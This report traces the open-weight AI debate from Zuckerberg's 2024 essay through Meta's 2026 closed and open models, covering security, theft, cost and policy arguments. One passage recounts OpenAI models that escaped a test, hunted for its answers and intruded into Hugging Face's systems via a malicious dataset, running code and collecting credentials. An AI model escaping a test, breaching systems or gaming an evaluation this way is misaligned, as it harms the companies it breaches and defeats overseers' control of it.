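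Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. He said a virus can kill within days, but a treatment can take years to reach people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected that some of the large actors in Zuckerberg's argument are authoritarian states. He also expected cyberattacks to do far more damage in countries with new institutions and little money.

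Zuckerberg's claim is most plausible in computer security. A defender can use a model to search their own code for security flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. Computing power is much less help against a disease that is already spreading. Zuckerberg has since become more careful about biological risk. In the 2026 essay he says it calls for "additional humility", and he wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster.

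The attack of July 2026 tested his claim in practice. The victim was Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code.

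The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. The job took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July to have this done (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

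Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but his staff had run into the problem he described. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that an American ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that worked.

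Zuckerberg cited the incident a few weeks later as a case of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. But Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with reconstructing the attack rather than with any patching. The incident also looks little like the contest he had imagined between a large institution and a small criminal, because the attackers were the stronger side. They were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers. One was an unreleased prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new public model. Hugging Face, a smaller company, expelled them with the help of a model that anyone can download.

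That is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models, but weaker evidence that defenders will win. The agents got in and took credentials before anyone stopped them, and they were not trying to cause damage. Every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was marked as a trial run. Closed providers could also meet part of the defenders' need by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

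In 2024 Zuckerberg had counted on everyone having similar models, but by August 2026 he had moved some way towards Mowshowitz's position and wanted defenders to have a head start. The new essay says that defenders will have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models. It proposes that labs give the government early versions of new models, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public release.

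### Theft and distillation

Zuckerberg also argues that closing American models would not stop China from getting them, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies' security is far too weak to prevent it. A few big companies and America's rivals would then have the best AI, he says, while startups and universities would not.

Miotti told TIME that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." Mowshowitz agreed that security at the labs was woefully inadequate and concluded that they should improve it. He noted that Meta guards many of its own secrets, so it evidently thinks some are worth guarding. He also argued that if no model can be kept secure, dangerous ones should be stopped before anyone builds them. Even some firm supporters of open weights told him they did not accept that theft was inevitable.

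Zuckerberg's argument can hold even if China gains something from open models. If China would soon steal the weights anyway, publishing them does America little harm and helps American startups a great deal. The argument therefore depends on how likely a theft is to succeed, and how soon.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to secure model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a lab and estimated which would be feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. They set out five levels of security to match these attackers. The main measures limit who can reach the weights and harden the systems that hold them. But they warned, according to SecurityWeek, that current methods probably cannot secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

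This supports what Zuckerberg says about the most capable spies, but it does not support publishing the weights, because publication gives them to every attacker on RAND's scale, including criminals whom modest precautions would have stopped.

Labs also have to protect the know-how a rival needs to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal it and notes that some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Know-how is harder to protect than weights, but RAND calls the task "not intractable".

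Zuckerberg's later writing weakens his argument further. In 2026 he called even a two-month lead over rivals "incredibly valuable". If he is right, delaying a thief by two months is worth a lot, and publishing the weights gives up that delay.

Chinese developers have used Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights, although Meta's terms forbade military use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Llama 3.1 8B that it had improved by training it on the outputs of its own stronger model, R1. In 2026 the best open-weight models came from China.

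Rivals can also learn from closed models through distillation, which doesn't require stealing any weights. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing this in 2026, and the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use distillation to copy technical features of American models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

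Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If Anthropic's accusation is right, it supports his claim that closing a model does not stop its abilities from spreading. But the owner of a closed model can cut off customers who seem to be copying it, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. Anyone who downloads open weights gets the original and can use it to generate as much training data as they can afford.

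### Common ground in July 2024

Mowshowitz had no objection to the 70B model and did not oppose the release of the 405B one, although he worried that it would help America's rivals. The precedent dismayed him, because he took Zuckerberg to be promising to keep releasing models whatever happened. He wanted a limit on how capable open models could be at any given time, or at least the same safety rules for them as for other models, and he would have welcomed the release if Zuckerberg had accepted a limit at some later point. A year later Zuckerberg said that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

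Farrugia-Roberts thought that more openness might be disastrous, but also that nobody should leave AI to OpenAI or Silicon Valley. He noted that Zuckerberg argues only that open AI is safer than closed AI, which does not show that either is good for the world.

The Carnegie Endowment found more agreement than the exchange of essays suggests. In April 2024 it brought together people from AI labs, universities and campaign groups, 18 of whom signed the resulting paper. Bateman and colleagues concluded that it was no longer accurate to speak of rigid camps for and against open models. The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should have kept closed. They also agreed that some future models, and perhaps a few existing ones, might call for restrictions, and for those they recommended "precautionary friction", such as releasing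 a model in stages. They left 17 questions open, including how to set the thresholds. Mowshowitz found all seven of their points of agreement reasonable, but doubted that the loudest advocates of open weights, now including Zuckerberg, would accept any compromise.

The US government took a similar position on 30 July. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones, evaluate it and be ready to act. NTIA admitted that under this plan, proof of danger might arrive only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model. If the weights were public by then, the government could restrict later models but could not withdraw that one.

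### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, a blogger who fears that superintelligent AI could turn on humanity, argued in August 2026 that people who share that fear should stay neutral about open weights. His Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats the danger of an AI takeover separately from the danger of human misuse.

On takeover, Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI reliably safe, so banning open models would still leave the technology with developers who can't ensure its safety. If the leading labs solve this problem, they will still be about six months ahead of the best open model and can use that time to prepare. The size of this lead is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

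Alexander worries more about misuse, but he expects small attacks to give warning of larger ones. Before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times as effective, it will make it twice as effective, and an attack at that stage might kill two people instead of one. He predicts that governments, which rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one, would then quickly ban open weights. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers that come without warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to strike. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point, because owning a model protects people from the companies that would otherwise control their access to it.

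Alexander himself names the best counterargument, which is that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack might become possible before any small one happens. If terrorists make one serious attempt every two years on average, and AI takes a year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt during that year would be about 61%. He replies that better tools would also encourage more attempts, and that hacking alone will alarm governments first.

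His argument also depends on the eventual ban being effective. The ban would not remove models already in circulation, and Chinese developers, who make the best open models, don't have to obey American law.

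## Zuckerberg's business case and predictions, July 2024 to December 2026

Zuckerberg also argues from the history of Unix that open models will win commercially. Several large computer companies once sold their own closed versions of that operating system. Linux, an open-source system modelled on Unix, first attracted programmers because it was cheap and they could change it as they liked. In his account, so many people then improved it and wrote software for it that it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. In July 2024 he thought AI was at the stage where closed systems still led but open ones were catching up fast.

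He expects developers to choose open models for much the same reasons, and also because no supplier can withdraw a model they have downloaded. Developers who use GPT-4o mini must replace it before OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, but anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B can keep running it.

Zuckerberg gave business reasons for releasing Llama openly. Apple charges fees on iPhone apps and blocks features it dislikes, and he argued that owning a good model would not be enough to protect Meta from similar treatment in AI. If Meta alone used Llama, nobody else would write tools for it or design chips to run it well, and Llama would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers adopted them as a standard. Zuckerberg also expected competitors to stay so close that Meta would lose little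 advantage by giving away any one model. Farrugia-Roberts suggested a motive that Zuckerberg left out: if competition turns models into a cheap commodity, Meta is well placed to dominate the social media that people build with them.

The comparison with Linux is weakest for new versions. Programmers worldwide can contribute to Linux itself, while people who fine-tune Llama can only change how an existing model behaves. Farrugia-Roberts pointed out that no amount of fine-tuning would have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.1. Meta had to train the new models from scratch, with data and code that it kept private. A developer who switched from OpenAI to Llama would therefore still depend on one company for every later model. Farrugia-Roberts wrote that he would trust Llama more if other people could continue developing it after a change in Zuckerberg's mood.

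### What Llama 3.1 405B cost to run

Zuckerberg claimed that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for roughly half the cost of GPT-4o, both for products that answer users immediately and for work that can wait. Mowshowitz collected hosting companies' prices from the week of the release, along with an estimate by a developer who posts as xjdr of what a host would need to charge to make a minimal profit. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 5,000 pages of customer letters, with 2 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens.

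| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate | $5.00 | $15.00 | $17.50 |
| GPT-4o, within a day | $2.50 | $7.50 | $8.75 |
| Llama 405B, xjdr's estimate | $3.00 | $7.00 | $9.50 |
| Llama 405B, a cheap host | $3.00 | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| Llama 70B | $0.80 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Llama cost 43% of GPT-4o's normal price at the cheap host and 54% on xjdr's estimate, so "roughly half" was fair. OpenAI offered a discount for work that could wait, which removed most of the saving. The saving also depended on the host. The most expensive one charged $35 per million output tokens, or $17.50 for the job's output alone, which was as much as GPT-4o charged for the whole job.

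Zuckerberg was writing about developers' own machines, where the cost of each job depends on how busy the machines are. A server with eight H100 chips, enough for the compressed version of the model, rents for $16 to $24 an hour at $2 to $3 per chip. To halve GPT-4o's price, the server would have to finish two or three of these jobs every hour, day and night. A firm with that much work could save money, but a few thousand letters a week would not be enough.

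The claim does not hold at all against smaller models. GPT-4o mini cost less than a tenth of what the cheap host charged for Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta's 70B model cost about a quarter. Most tasks do not need the largest model, so many developers were not choosing between the two models Zuckerberg compared.

Mowshowitz explained that open models tend to be cheap for their size because any company can host them, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the machines, while OpenAI's price includes a profit. This benefits users but leaves nothing to pay for training the next model. The developer of an open model therefore needs another source of income, as Meta had in 2024 with advertising.

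### Meta closes its best models

Zuckerberg predicted that from 2025 Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. In November, Fortune (2024) judged that Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy. But Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, did not take the lead, and a Bloomberg report in Jewish World Review says that the Llama family "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley".

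Meta then hired a new research team, named it Meta Superintelligence Labs and gave priority to models that it could keep closed and charge for. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the "novel safety concerns" of superintelligence. Nolan recalls that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large change in what models could do might make it unsafe to release them.

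On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model, according to remio's *Meta's First Closed-Source AI Model Arrives*. It ranked fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that Llama could become the industry standard by staying competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation", but Meta's new generation was closed, and Meta seemed likely to retire Llama.

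Four months later Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August, the day Zuckerberg's second essay came out, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta had trained Glimmer by distillation from Muse Spark. Zuckerberg also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them.

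Meta kept its promise on 15 October, but by then it had three better models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), without saying whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta had come close to the lead Zuckerberg predicted for 2025, but more than a year late and with closed models.

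The open model, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, whereas Llama 3.1 405B had needed specialised servers. Meta gave the open model extra safety training, but anyone with the weights can try to undo it. Lambert thinks that the model is a retrained Muse Spark 1.2 and that the retraining lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point.

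Its licence is in some ways stricter than Llama's, which required only the very largest companies to ask for permission. Lambert explains that a company that puts the new model in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Thousands of companies are that large. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may train other models on them, which Meta allowed with Llama 3.1. Muse Glimmer has the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

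Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, has since said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson (2026), *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasts this with a podcast on which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, so the two positions are compatible if "secret" means that nobody outside the company can use the model. However, Zuckerberg's 2024 essay had asked for more than paid access.

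Meta also now earns income by selling access to its models. It offers Muse Wonder to developers through a paid service, and a stronger version to subscribers of its programming tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). If Meta published the weights, other companies could host the models and undercut its prices, so it now has the same commercial reason as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep its best model closed. Meta has not ruled out opening the Wonder models. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Wang told Fried (2026), "We're still committed to open source."

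In July 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that Zuckerberg and other leading advocates of open weights would accept no reasonable compromise, and that only the law could restrain them. Meta has since closed its best models, though no law required it to. Its current practice resembles the limit on open models' capability that Mowshowitz wanted, because it releases a weaker model than its best and first checks it against a list of severe risks. But Meta sets this limit itself, and the limit rises whenever Meta builds a better model. It closed its best models partly to make money, and it could open them again for the same reason, for instance if it fell behind and needed to win back developers.

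### Who uses open models, and who makes them

Zuckerberg called the release of Llama 3.1 a turning point after which most developers would begin to use mainly open models. In the United States this had not happened by August 2026, when Nolan described a market increasingly dominated by companies that sell controlled access to their models. Revenue overstates their lead, because a developer who downloads a model pays its maker nothing. Demand for open models is also growing faster than before. Lambert dates the acceleration to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, and credits it with making open models good enough to carry out long tasks on their own as agents. Use of open models has grown, as Zuckerberg predicted, but they have not displaced closed ones as soon as he expected.

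He was also wrong about whose models people would use. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would rank above the best Western one without two October 2026 releases, Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Muse Spark Open performs better than GLM-5.2 and about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but worse than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which two Chinese companies released in July and August. Lambert estimates that the new American models have roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

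Other Western companies have also released open-weight models. Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

The gap between the best open and closed models is harder to state as a single number. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Scott Alexander estimated that closed models were about six months ahead. A lead of that size matters a great deal to users who need the best model, but very little for tasks such as sorting customer letters.

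In the dispute over Linux, Farrugia-Roberts was right that volunteers could not continue Llama without Meta. But when Meta changed its mind, developers who wanted open weights did not have to go back to OpenAI, because they could switch to the Chinese models GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek. Competition between companies kept open weights available, where Zuckerberg had expected a community built around one model to do so. This is less dependable, since each of those companies could also stop publishing its weights. Lambert finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality, even when the Chinese ones come out first.

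### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and that the Trump administration also weighed sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, about a week after the model's release, 25 organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

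The letter repeats much of Zuckerberg's case from two years earlier, including the history of open-source software. Its signatories argue that America will lead in AI if factories, hospitals and small businesses use it widely, regardless of who has the best model. They say open weights help because startups and universities can build on them without paying frontier prices, and customers can avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful attempts to copy closed models call for targeted measures.

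They concede more on safety than Zuckerberg did in 2024. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders may not notice when closed models go wrong, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

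The letter does not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 organisations by the Monday, and by 2 August there were 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX.

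In 2024 Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the loudest supporters of open weights were a small core, often with strong financial incentives. The core is no longer small, but he had a point about the incentives. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues that a company's source of income helps predict its view. OpenAI and Google are exceptions, as both signed despite making money from closed models. Anthropic, which also makes money from closed models, did not sign.

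David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American labs from competition. He said such a ban would do little for security, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would restrict. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing the model.

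Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

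The main disagreement is over the tests. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before release. His approach suits open weights better, because nobody can recall an open model after it has done demonstrable harm. It also answers the signatories' complaint that governments assume closed models are safer, since both kinds would undergo the same tests. But Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and the best open models are Chinese. He hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Without that cooperation, American tests could delay Meta's open models, but people could still download Chinese ones such as Kimi.
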